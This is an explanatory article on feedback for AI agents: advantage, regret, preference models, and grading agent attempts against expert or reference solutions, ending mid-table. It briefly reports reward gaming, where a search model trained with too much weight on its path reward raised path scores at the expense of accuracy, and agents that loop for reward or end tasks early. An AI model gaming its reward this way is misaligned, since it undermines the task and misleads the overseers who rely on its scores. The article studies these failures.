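# Comparing an agent's strategy against alternative or reference solutions when giving feedback

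## What does it mean to judge a strategy against an alternative?

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that works on a task over many steps. It takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and acts again. Feedback is any signal about this behaviour that people or training software use to change it. It can be about a single step (this command was a mistake) or the end result (the tests pass). Comparative feedback on strategy compares the agent's overall approach with another way of doing the same task.

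Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions rather than from labelled examples.

### Basic terms

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action $a$ in each situation, or state, $s$. For most current agents, the policy is the language model, and the state is whatever the model has read and written so far. A *trajectory* is the full record of actions and observations in one attempt. A *rollout* is one run of the policy to the end of the task, from the start or from some point in the middle. *Strategy* is a looser term for the approach a trajectory follows. This approach may only become visible over dozens of steps, and two trajectories can share a strategy without sharing a single command.

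Many agent tasks end with a *verifier*, an automatic check such as a test suite. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the expected result of an attempt is simply its probability of success. The *value* $V(s)$ is the expected final result from state $s$ if a stated policy carries on from there. $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation once the agent has taken a particular action $a$ in that state. The difference between the two is the *advantage*:

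$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the advantage as the benefit of an action relative to the average action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes it as the gain from taking action $a$ once and then returning to the policy, compared with following the policy throughout. The subtracted value, $V(s)$, is the *baseline*. Because $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the policy's own choices, the advantages average to zero over those choices. Even a poor policy therefore has some actions that look at least as good as average.

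*Regret* replaces the agent's usual behaviour with the best achievable behaviour. With $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the values under an optimal policy, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, write the regret of one step as

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed and an optimal policy in place of the agent's own. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. $Q^*$ is the expected return if all play after the action is optimal, so a step's regret includes only the expected return lost through that step, not losses from later mistakes. Knox and colleagues compute the regret of a longer stretch of a trajectory by adding up the regrets of its steps.

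### A failing data pipeline

Suppose a company's nightly data pipeline, a chain of programs that collects sales records, cleans them and loads them into a database, has started to fail, and an agent has to repair it. One strategy is to patch symptoms: read the error message, fix the line that raised it, run the pipeline again, move on to the next error. This succeeds 30% of the time. The other strategy is to trace the root cause by following the bad records upstream to the place where they first go wrong. This succeeds 80% of the time. The agent patches in 90% of its attempts and traces in the other 10%, so its average success rate is

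$$0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.35$$

(The figures are illustrative, not measurements.)

If the agent chooses a strategy once at the start and doesn't switch, the advantage of patching is 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, and the advantage of tracing is +0.45. The regret of patching is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. A human expert, who prefers to rewrite the faulty module from scratch, succeeds 60% of the time, so patching is 0.30 below the expert.

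### Why sound steps can make a poor plan

In one of the patching attempts, a date field is empty, so the agent fills in a default. The next run stops on a duplicate key, so the agent removes the duplicates. Each action responds to a real error and makes it go away, so a reviewer who considers the actions one at a time has little reason to object to any of them. That reviewer won't notice that the agent never started an investigation.

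In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy if it always takes the action with the highest step score, where the score depends only on the current state and the action. Suppose the score ranks action $a$ above action $b$ in some state. Then for any task of two or more steps and any number $M$, there is an environment without randomness that fits those scores and in which the agent collects 0 while the best policy collects at least $M$. In this environment, $a$ leads to a dead end and $b$ leads to the reward, which is possible because a step score places no limit on later rewards. Keeping several partial plans at once doesn't remove the problem if the agent uses the same step scores to choose which plans to keep.

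This worst-case result shows that step scores cannot guarantee a good plan, not that they usually mislead. The result also depends on what goes into the score, since Wang and colleagues don't assume that the score is tied to long-run results. If the score were $Q^*$, an agent that always picked the top-scoring action would follow an optimal policy, as Murphy sets out, so grading step by step can work in principle. But to know $Q^*$ for a step, a judge (a person or model that scores trajectories) must know how the task would go after that step and after the other available steps, so the judge is already comparing alternatives.

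Even a judge with this knowledge can approve a bad plan one step at a time. Suppose the agent in the example can switch from patching to tracing at any point, but each patch makes the original fault harder to find and lowers the best achievable success rate by 0.05. Ten patches lower that rate from 0.80 to 0.30, a total regret of 0.50, yet a judge who approves any step with a regret below 0.10 will approve all ten.

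Sometimes the judge's instructions don't ask for an assessment of the plan. *StraTA* (2026), a training method in which the agent states a strategy in advance and then acts under it, includes a prompt for the model to review its own steps. Under that prompt, a step is problematic only if it neither follows the strategy nor moves the task forward. If the strategy were "fix each error as it appears", no patch in the pipeline would count as problematic. This is a reasonable way to check whether the agent kept to its plan, but it doesn't test whether the plan was good.

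One might instead score the whole path for directness. *StaRPO* (2026) observes that a chain of reasoning can be consistent from each step to the next and still make no progress. It represents the reasoning as a path through a semantic space and divides the distance between the path's two ends by the length of the route. The implicit alternative is a straight line. The ratio penalises wandering but can't by itself penalise a wrong destination, so an agent that went directly to a patch could score very well.

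### Why a pass or a fail does not grade the plan

The verifier at the end of the task does respond to the destination, but it checks one attempt, and the quality of a strategy is a matter of how often it works. Take 100 attempts at the pipeline. In 90 of them the agent patches, with 27 passes and 63 fails. In the other 10 it traces the cause, with 8 passes and 2 fails. Of the 35 passes, 27 come from the worse strategy. A developer who kept the passing attempts as examples for the agent to imitate would be collecting patching by more than three to one, simply because the agent patches so much. (The passes may also hide a chaotic process, as Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, found among coding agents.)

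Subtracting a baseline helps only on average. A patching attempt that passes gets 1 − 0.35 = +0.65, and one that fails gets −0.35. Since 30% of patching attempts pass and 70% fail, their average score is −0.05, the advantage computed above, but no single attempt receives that score. A patching attempt that passes by luck still gets strong praise, and a tracing attempt that fails by bad luck gets the same −0.35 as a failed patching attempt.

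The result also doesn't show which decision led to it. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions were responsible for a reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the common practice for language models, which is to compute one number from the complete trajectory and give it to all the tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The decision to patch then gets the same credit as a routine command to list files.

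### The verdict depends on the comparison

Here is each strategy in the pipeline example against each baseline.

| Strategy | Success rate | Against the agent's own average (0.35) | Against the expert (0.60) | Against the best strategy (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch symptoms | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Rewrite the module | 0.60 | +0.25 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Trace the root cause | 0.80 | +0.45 | +0.20 | 0.00 |

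The strategies rank in the same order in every column, but the size of the score changes, and often its sign does too. Rewriting the module is clearly better than what the agent usually does, as good as the expert's strategy, and well short of the best one.

Whether the choice of baseline matters depends on how the scores are used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents the standard result that a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected update to the policy unchanged and alters only its variance, which is how much the update varies from one sample to the next. In the table, tracing beats patching by 0.50 in all three columns, so a training method that shifts probability from one to the other based on that gap will, on average, shift it equally whichever baseline it subtracts. But much feedback does depend on the baseline. A developer may keep only the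 attempts with positive scores, in which case rewriting is kept under one baseline and discarded under another. Or a person may read that patching was 0.05 below average and conclude that nothing much is wrong.

The agent's own average is also a moving standard. If $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent patches, the advantage of patching over that average is $-0.50(1-p)$. The advantage is zero for an agent that always patches, because its average then comes entirely from patching. It is −0.05 at $p = 0.9$ and −0.25 at $p = 0.5$. Patching works 30% of the time in all three cases, but its advantage falls as the agent patches less and its average rises.

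Judging how good a strategy was requires choosing what to compare it with, even when the measure is regret. Regret compares the strategy with the best achievable result, which doesn't depend on the agent's habits but does depend on what counts as achievable. Murphy defines regret relative to the best policy within some chosen class of policies. If the class contains only patching and rewriting, the regret of patching is 0.30. Adding tracing raises it to 0.50. If an engineer then discovered a method that worked 95% of the time, and the class included it, the regret would rise to 0.65 with no change in what the agent had done.

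People who give feedback often leave it unnamed. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose to read feedback of nearly every kind as a choice from a set of options $C$, which may be explicit or only implied. The probability that a person picks option $c^*$ is

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c^*))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c))}$$

where $r(c)$ is the expected reward of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The alternatives sit in the denominator. Let reward be the success rate in the pipeline example and set $\beta$ to 10. Offered a choice between patching and leaving the pipeline broken, the person picks patching about 95% of the time. Offered patching or tracing, the same person picks patching less than 1% of the time.

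Switching a robot off is, on this reading, a choice between what it had done so far followed by standing still, and what it was about to do. Even plain reward and punishment fit the scheme. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so they treat a punishment as a comparison with the behaviour the person had in mind, which the robot may never have seen. They also point out the danger: when the set of options is only implied, the system may guess it wrongly and draw the wrong lesson. A thumbs-down on a patched pipeline could mean that the person expected a search for the root cause, or just that they expected a fix that lasted the night. (Whether people really judge by missed alternatives rather than by results is an empirical matter, and Knox and colleagues side with missed alternatives.)

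Some kinds of feedback identify the alternative more clearly than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a correction as a comparison between the improved trajectory and the agent's own, so both are specified. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), by contrast, a person rates a single trajectory by choosing a number on a scale. The person may well be comparing it with some other approach, but the rating doesn't show which one.

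### Where the alternatives come from

A *reference* is an alternative fixed in advance as the standard. It can come from an expert who does the task independently or corrects the agent's attempt. If a task has several good solutions, the reference can be a set of known ones, and if the best solution can be calculated exactly, it can serve as the reference. Sahoo and colleagues merge several passing solutions into one reference. An attempt can also be compared with the agent's other attempts at the same task, which form a *group*, and scored relative to them. *TRCA* (2026), for example, scores whether a rollout did better or worse than the others from the same starting point. *BLPO* (2026) adds a narrower comparison between different actions that the agent took in the same context.

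Finally, one can deliberately produce the alternative with a *branch*, a rollout that starts from an intermediate point of an earlier trajectory and takes a different action there. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar lookahead, which simulates several candidate actions from the current state and compares where they lead. In the pipeline, one would return to the first error message, make the agent patch in some branches and trace in others, and count how many of each end with a working pipeline.

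## Do people judge behaviour by its results or by what could have been done instead?

A common way to train an AI system from human feedback is to show people two stretches of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and work out from many such choices what they value. This requires a *preference model*, an assumption about what leads a person to choose one stretch over the other. Most training methods assume that people add up the reward in each stretch and tend to prefer the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each stretch falls short of optimal behaviour. Using the wrong preference model can lead to wrong conclusions about what people value, even when their choices are sensible.

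### Two models of the same choice

The *partial return* of a stretch $\sigma$, written $\Sigma_\sigma r$, is the total reward collected during it. Under the partial-return model, the probability that a person prefers $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r\big)$$

The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The regret model has the same shape, but compares the regret of the two stretches, summed over their steps. Less regret is better, so the order of subtraction flips:

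$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one stretch, the car starts out safe and drives towards the wall. The stretch ends with a crash imminent, so there is no penalty yet. In the other, a crash is already likely at the start, and the car escapes with a scrape, which incurs a small penalty. The partial-return model ranks the drive towards the wall higher, while the regret model ranks the escape higher because the car did as well as it could from a bad position.

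Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1, a crash has a reward of −100, and the car in the first stretch can no longer avoid the crash. The partial returns are 0 and −1, so the partial-return model predicts that 73% of people prefer the drive towards the wall. The regrets are 100 and 0, so the regret model predicts that almost everyone prefers the escape.

The two models sometimes agree exactly. If transitions are deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the regret of a stretch simplifies to

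$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

This is the best result available at the start, minus the sum of what the stretch collected and the best result still available at its end. If both stretches begin in the same state, the start values cancel. If both also end the task, nothing is left to gain, so the end values are zero. Only the partial returns then remain, so the two formulas give the same probability.

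Two complete attempts at the same task meet two of these three conditions, so any remaining disagreement between the models comes from luck. In the pipeline example, suppose a patching attempt passed and a tracing attempt failed, both because of chance events in the environment. The partial returns are 1 and 0, so the partial-return model predicts that 73% of people prefer the patching attempt. The regrets are 0.50 and 0, so the regret model predicts that 62% prefer the tracing attempt.

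### What people did in a delivery game

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the score and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. Each move subtracts 1 or 2, depending on the road surface, while a coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. After some practice rounds, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move stretches. The researchers discarded the answers of 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Many of these preferences were about pairs chosen because the two models disagreed on them.

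The measure of fit was cross-entropy loss on choices not used to fit the models, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people chose. A model that always assigns 50% has a loss of 0.693. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.620 and the regret model 0.573. This means the partial-return model gave the observed choices a probability of about 54% on (geometric) average, and the regret model about 56%. The regret model fits better, but neither predicts individual choices well, partly because of the hard pairs and because participants could also answer "same".

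Knox and colleagues then fitted the weight of each part of the regret formula to the data. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the partial-return model gives both the start value and the end value a weight of 0, while the regret model gives them −1 and +1. The fitted weights were −0.53 for the start value and +0.94 for the end value, and the loss fell to 0.548.

These weights are probably the most direct answer to whether people judge by results or by missed alternatives. Participants weighted the van's position at the end of a stretch almost as heavily as the regret model does, so they weren't just adding up rewards. But they gave the start value, which represents what could have been done instead, only about half the weight that the regret model does. Difficulty alone doesn't obviously explain the gap, because finding the best route from the start of a three-move stretch is about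 as hard as finding it from the end.

The choice of model also affected what a system learned from these preferences. Both models led to near-optimal driving with large sets of preferences, but the regret model did so more often with small sets. If anything, the comparison favoured partial return, since the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model had produced driving worse than random moves.

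### When regret is read as reward

If people judge partly by regret, it is odd that systems trained under the partial-return model have worked so well. Knox and colleagues offer an explanation in their 2023 paper. A method built on partial return fits a number to each step so that the totals predict people's choices. If the choices come from regret, those numbers are the optimal advantages, which are the steps' regrets with the sign reversed. The method then wrongly uses these advantages as rewards and trains an agent to maximise their total.

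The mistake is harmless when the advantages are exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so an agent gets the highest total by always acting optimally. Training can also be faster, because each action's immediate score already includes its consequences.

Problems arise when the system learns the advantages with some error. The two stretches in a pair have the same number of steps, so adding a constant to every step's score changes none of the predicted choices, and the data can't determine the constant. But the constant matters when the length of a task can vary. If the best actions come out at +0.1 instead of 0, the agent can go round in circles, collecting a little reward each time, and never finish. If they come out at −0.1, every step lowers the total reward, so the agent has a reason to end the task early, even badly.

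Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated training runs on small grid worlds. They compared an agent that treated the learned advantages as rewards with one that simply took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the optimal policy ended the task. It helps to include steps after the end of the task, each worth zero, in the comparisons. This moves the best scores closer to 0, though not all the way. (The regret model itself generated the preferences in these runs, so they show what follows if people judge by regret and are no further evidence that they do.)

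The problem largely didn't affect chatbots of the time, because their training treated each response as a complete one-step task. An agent that collects learned rewards over hundreds of steps wouldn't have that protection.

### Moving people towards one model

Another option is to keep the training method and change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game, randomly assigning participants to different versions of the task.

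When the screen showed either the partial return or the regret of each stretch, people's choices moved towards the quantity shown, in groups of about 40. This is only a proof of concept, because the display requires the true reward, which a real project is trying to find out. Teaching people to calculate either quantity also moved their choices towards it, in groups of ten. However, only the training in partial return carried over when the trainees moved on to a different game with different rewards.

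Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people, and those participants did report more difficulty concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because people with no training already followed the regret model more closely than people trained in partial return followed the partial-return model.

The easiest intervention is to reword the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced a smaller shift towards regret, which wasn't statistically significant. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, hoping they would give weight to how things had turned out, but the only significant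 shift was towards regret, which doesn't depend on luck.

Interface and wording clearly can influence these judgements, but the evidence on wording is limited. The groups had nine or ten people each, and the tests compared individual answers, which are not independent when one person gives about 50. Closer agreement with a model is also not always an improvement. People trained in partial return followed that model more closely, but the system learned worse rewards from their choices than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that choices based on partial return leave out.

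### Does the person know what optimal behaviour looks like?

The regret model assumes that people can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true where people have less expertise. They designed the delivery game so that bad moves would be easy to spot and the best route hard to find, and the regret model still fitted better. But their participants could see the whole map, knew what everything on it was worth, and judged only three moves at a time. Someone reviewing a long pipeline repair has none of these advantages. If it never occurs to them that the agent could have traced the fault, they won't judge patching to be suboptimal.

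Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, a method for training a policy directly from preferences between short stretches, ask less of the person. In their model, the person needs to foresee only how the policy on display would carry on:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big([R(\sigma_1) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat{Q}(\sigma_1)] - [R(\sigma_2) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat{Q}(\sigma_2)]\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps in each stretch, $R$ is the reward from every step but the last, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. $\hat{Q}$ is the person's estimate of the reward from the last step onward if the same policy continues. This estimate may be wrong by up to $\nu$. This model also gets the car example right, provided the person can see that the car is about to crash. It has no start value, so it doesn't account for what the agent could have done instead.

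Feedback that leaves out the optimal policy can undervalue a good idea that the agent can't yet carry through. Suppose the pipeline agent opens the upstream records, the first move in tracing the fault, but in 80% of such cases soon goes back to patching. Its chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.40. A person who foresees this will rate the move at 0.40, while one who imagines perfect follow-through will rate it at 0.80. The lower rating gives the agent much less encouragement to look upstream.

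The model also implies a trade-off in how long a stretch of behaviour to show. When the stretch is short, the judgement depends heavily on the person's forecast, including any errors in it. Longer stretches reduce that dependence, but the person can judge fewer of them in the same viewing time. Assmus and colleagues derive an error bound with one term for each effect, and in tests with a simulated running robot, the best length grew with the total amount of behaviour the judge could view. However, the judge was also simulated, and its "forecast" was the reward that the rest of the run actually earned. Whether people foresee a policy's behaviour in this way remains untested.

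For language models, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, combine the two ideas. Citing research in cognitive psychology, they argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and by comparing it with what the writer could have done. Their regret is $V^*(s) - Q^{\mu}(s,a)$, where $\mu$ is the policy that actually produced the behaviour. (Their full version also includes a term for staying close to a reference model.) It still measures from the best achievable result, but it charges a step with the mistakes that the agent is likely to make afterwards. For the pipeline agent's first look upstream, the models give these scores:

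| Model | Score for the first look upstream | What the person has to know or foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Reward of 0 so far | Only the rewards |
| Assmus and colleagues | Expected result of 0.40 | How this agent would continue |
| Regret, Knox and colleagues | Regret of 0 | The best available behaviour |
| Regret, Kim and colleagues | Regret of 0.40 | Both |

Training with this form of regret works fairly well. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers, the larger of two models trained this way won 60.1% of comparisons. The same model won 44.5% when trained with DPO, a standard method for learning from preferences. KTO, which draws on psychological research into how people weigh gains and losses, did better than both, with 63.9%.

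These results are harder to see as support for the psychology. The general training preferences were synthetic, and the mathematics preferences simply ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. A person who cared only about results would rank them the same way.

### Can people judge a trajectory alone?

Every model so far describes a person comparing two stretches of behaviour. But reviewers of agents often read and score a single log, so they have to imagine any alternative themselves.

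Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, asked five annotators to rate the progress made in 96 agent runs on 12 tasks. The annotators read the execution logs but did not know whether a run had passed the official verifier. On average, they gave passing runs 8.86 out of 10 and failing runs 7.88. They agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.466, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

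The annotators had alternatives to judge each run against, since they saw eight runs of each task and also compared them with one another. But they often couldn't see the result, and Qin and colleagues blame the generous judgments on logs that don't show the final state of the files. Some of that generosity may have been fair, since a run can do most of a task and still fail. In one of their examples, the log supported all nine items on a checklist of requirements, but the verifier rejected the saved file. So comparing runs is no substitute for seeing how they ended. More specific questions may help. When two people judged the same individual requirement, they agreed all 12 times, although 12 is a very small number.

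Research on consumer choice offers better evidence on how people judge things alone. *The evaluability hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) describes four experiments with college students on how preferences change between joint evaluation, in which people see the options together, and separate evaluation, in which they see only one. One experiment used two second-hand music dictionaries, both published in 1993. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new, while dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for A ($24) than for B ($20), but those who saw both preferred B.

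Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate on their own. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People therefore judge a dictionary by its cover when they see it alone, and take the number of entries into account when they can compare it with another dictionary.

The effect can even make people value a larger set less than a smaller one. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces plus 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets together. Hsee, Blount, Loewenstein and a colleague review many studies that found reversals between joint and separate evaluation.

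None of these people were judging AI agents, but the parallel is plausible. Error messages and abandoned attempts in an agent's log are like the torn cover, since anyone can see them. The quality of the strategy is more like the number of entries. A patching attempt in which every fix works at once may look better on its own than a tracing attempt with twenty minutes of apparently aimless reading. A reviewer who sees both has a chance to notice that only one attempt involved looking for the cause. This is a reason to have people or model judges rank trajectories instead of scoring each one separately. But ranking helps in this way only if the better strategy is in the pair. A reviewer with two patching attempts can decide which was tidier and still not realise that tracing was possible.

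## How is an agent's attempt graded against an expert's solution?

An expert's solution can show a judge a strategy that the agent rarely or never tries. For example, if an engineer once rewrote a faulty module to repair the same pipeline the agent is working on, a judge with the engineer's log doesn't need to think of that option unaided. The judge can check whether the agent took the expert's steps, or use those steps only to find where a failed attempt went wrong. Other methods reward the agent for agreeing with the expert's plan, or train a model to tell the expert's work from the agent's. The choice of grading method matters most when the agent finds a better strategy than the expert's.

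### Matching the expert's path

*AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an agent followed the expert's route. The agent answers questions about advertising campaigns by calling tools, meaning outside software such as a database. The researchers collected 2,000 real requests from an advertising platform and recorded the tool calls experts made as they resolved each one with the platform's standard tools. After cleaning and selection, 225 tasks remained, each with the shortest and most direct expert solution as its reference.

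Recording the expert's calls also lets the benchmark grade tasks whose correct answer changes every day, such as "Get the total cost across all accounts yesterday". The benchmark replays those calls on current data to get the current answer.

The same route is then used to measure *trajectory coverage*. A run counts as covered only if the agent calls the required tools in a valid order, gets the key parameters right and respects any constraints in the request. A model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges whether the run qualifies. The measure is all-or-nothing, so an agent that makes every call correctly except for one wrong date range scores the same as an agent that calls nothing useful.

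The best of the ten models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, answered 76.9% of the requests correctly on the first try and had a trajectory coverage of 82.7%. Trajectory coverage can be higher than accuracy because an agent can make all the right calls and then miscalculate. On the hardest tasks, which require a judgement based on several conditions, its accuracy was 61.4% and its trajectory coverage was 69.9%. Across the ten models, trajectory coverage and accuracy had a correlation of 0.994.

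Hu and colleagues take this correlation as support for using trajectory coverage as a proxy for quality, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares averages for whole models. A more capable model tends both to find the expert's route and to get the right answer, whether or not leaving that route harms a particular run. The published prompt also has the judge grade the answer and the path in the same reply, so one grade may influence the other.

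On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4 was right only 55.4% of the time on its first try, but it got at least one of three tries right on 73.5% of them, more than any other model. Hu and colleagues suggest that with several tries it found valid routes other than the reference. Trajectory coverage gives no credit for those routes, which is a good reason to report it alongside accuracy, as Hu and colleagues do.

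In the pipeline example, suppose the engineer's rewrite is the reference. Tracing succeeds 80% of the time and patching 30%, but they get the same grade because neither matches the rewrite. Building the reference from several good solutions would reduce this problem.

### Finding where a failed attempt went wrong

It's safer to consult the reference only after a failure. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does this to improve an agent's *harness* without changing its language model. The harness is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour, including prompts, tools and code.

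Their reference solutions come from the agent itself rather than a human expert. Before the improvement process starts, the agent receives each training question with the correct answer and has up to five tries to produce a working path to that answer. A separate evaluation agent rejects any try that merely restates the answer, and accepts one that uses appropriate tools and reaches the answer by valid steps. One advantage is that the agent can carry out every step in the reference. But if all five tries fail, the task has no reference, and such tasks may well be the ones where a reference would help most.

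When the agent later fails a task while working without the answer, an optimisation agent compares the two paths to find the first action where they differ. It prioritises this point as the likely root cause, because later errors often follow from an earlier one. It then groups failures with similar causes and proposes changes to the harness. Another agent rejects changes that copy training answers into the harness or add too many worked examples. Each remaining change must not reduce accuracy on the current batch of 40 tasks, and must not reduce it by more than 2.5 percentage points on either of the two previous batches.

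For the pipeline, one could tell the agent which upstream program corrupts the dates and ask it to demonstrate a repair. In this reference run, the agent might read the error message and then open the upstream records, whereas in the failed run it fills in a default date after reading the same message. Comparing the runs would identify the default date as the mistake and the later patches as its consequences.

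On a dataset of questions about cloud networks, the method raised the accuracy of an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B from 43.4% to 86.9%, while the best of three rival methods reached 65.3%. Without the reference comparison, accuracy was only 57.8%. Accuracy fell less without the grouping of errors (to 68.6%) or the check for copied answers and excess examples (to 80.1%). But Jiang and colleagues removed these parts only on this dataset, where their method had by far its largest lead. On the other four datasets, it beat the best rival by 0.7 to 2.9 points, so the references may matter much less there.

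The first difference also may not be the first mistake. Two good engineers might start by opening different files, and an agent that knows the answer may take a step it would otherwise have no reason to take, such as going straight to the faulty program. The evaluation agent can confirm that this step is valid, but it's harder to confirm that someone without the answer would have thought of it. Feedback based on such a step would blame the agent for not knowing the answer in advance. The accuracy checks should catch some of the resulting bad changes, since they depend on how the agent performs without the answer.

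### Rewarding the agent's plan or the expert's

Agreement with the reference can be part of the reward, instead of being used to diagnose failures. *Search-P1* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that answers questions by searching repeatedly. The model has to write a plan before it searches. A stronger language model writes the reference, a plan with only the essential steps, from the question and the correct answer. This reference is labelled "Expert plan" in the instructions for the evaluator, another model, although no human expert wrote it.

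The evaluator counts steps to calculate two scores. The first is for carrying out the agent's own plan:

$$S_{\text{self}} = q \times \frac{n_{\text{done}}}{n_{\text{plan}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{done}}}{n_{\text{actions}}}$$

Here $q$ is the evaluator's rating of the plan, from 0.2 for a bad one to 1.2 for an excellent one. The agent planned $n_{\text{plan}}$ steps, carried out $n_{\text{done}}$ of them, and took $n_{\text{actions}}$ actions in total. The other score is for agreement with the reference:

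$$S_{\text{ref}} = \frac{n_{\text{match}}}{n_{\text{ref}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{match}}}{n_{\text{actions}}}$$

where $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of steps in the reference and $n_{\text{match}}$ is how many of them the agent completed, in any order. The last fraction in each formula penalises unnecessary actions.

The path reward is the higher of the two scores, so the agent doesn't have to do well on both. Suppose the reference has three steps, and the agent makes all four searches it planned, completing two of those steps. Its agreement score is 2/3 × 2/4 = 0.33. If the evaluator rates the plan 1.0, the agent's score for its own plan is 1.0, and so is the path reward. If the evaluator rates the plan 0.2, the path reward is the agreement score, 0.33.

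Xia and colleagues chose the maximum so that a weak reference wouldn't hold back a model that had found something better. This protection depends on $q$, which keeps an agent from getting full marks by faithfully carrying out a bad plan. But it also means that an original plan gets full marks only if the evaluator recognises that it's good. The evaluator sees the reference plan when judging, so it may rate a plan lower just because it looks nothing like the reference.

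In the total reward, the final answer has a weight of 0.6, the path reward 0.3, and correct formatting 0.1. Some wrong answers get partial credit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.3% on seven public question sets, compared with 39.6% for Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards only the final answer. The average fell to 42.0% without the score for agreement with the reference, and to 44.2% without the score for the agent's own plan. Both scores helped, but agreement with the reference seems to have added more. When the path reward had too much weight, the model learned to raise its path scores at the expense of accuracy.

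### Training a critic to recognise the expert

The methods so far require a definition of matching the expert, which is hard to write for an essay or a poem. The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the expert's text word by word. This method gives the model little guidance once its own work departs from the examples.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour. A single language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and gives an answer. As the critic, it sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer side by side and has to pick out the expert's, or declare a tie. Training improves both roles at once. The rewards are:

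| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ | $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ |

In a test of different settings on mathematics problems, the best values were 0.55 for $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ and 0.60 for $\tau_{\text{pol}}$. A critic that can't tell the answers apart would average 0.5 by guessing but gets 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it does better to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. The policy then gets 0.60 for an answer that looks as good as the expert's, instead of a 0 or 1 that depends on the critic's guess.

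This worked well on three quite different tasks, none of which involved a long series of actions:

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Adversarial critic | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
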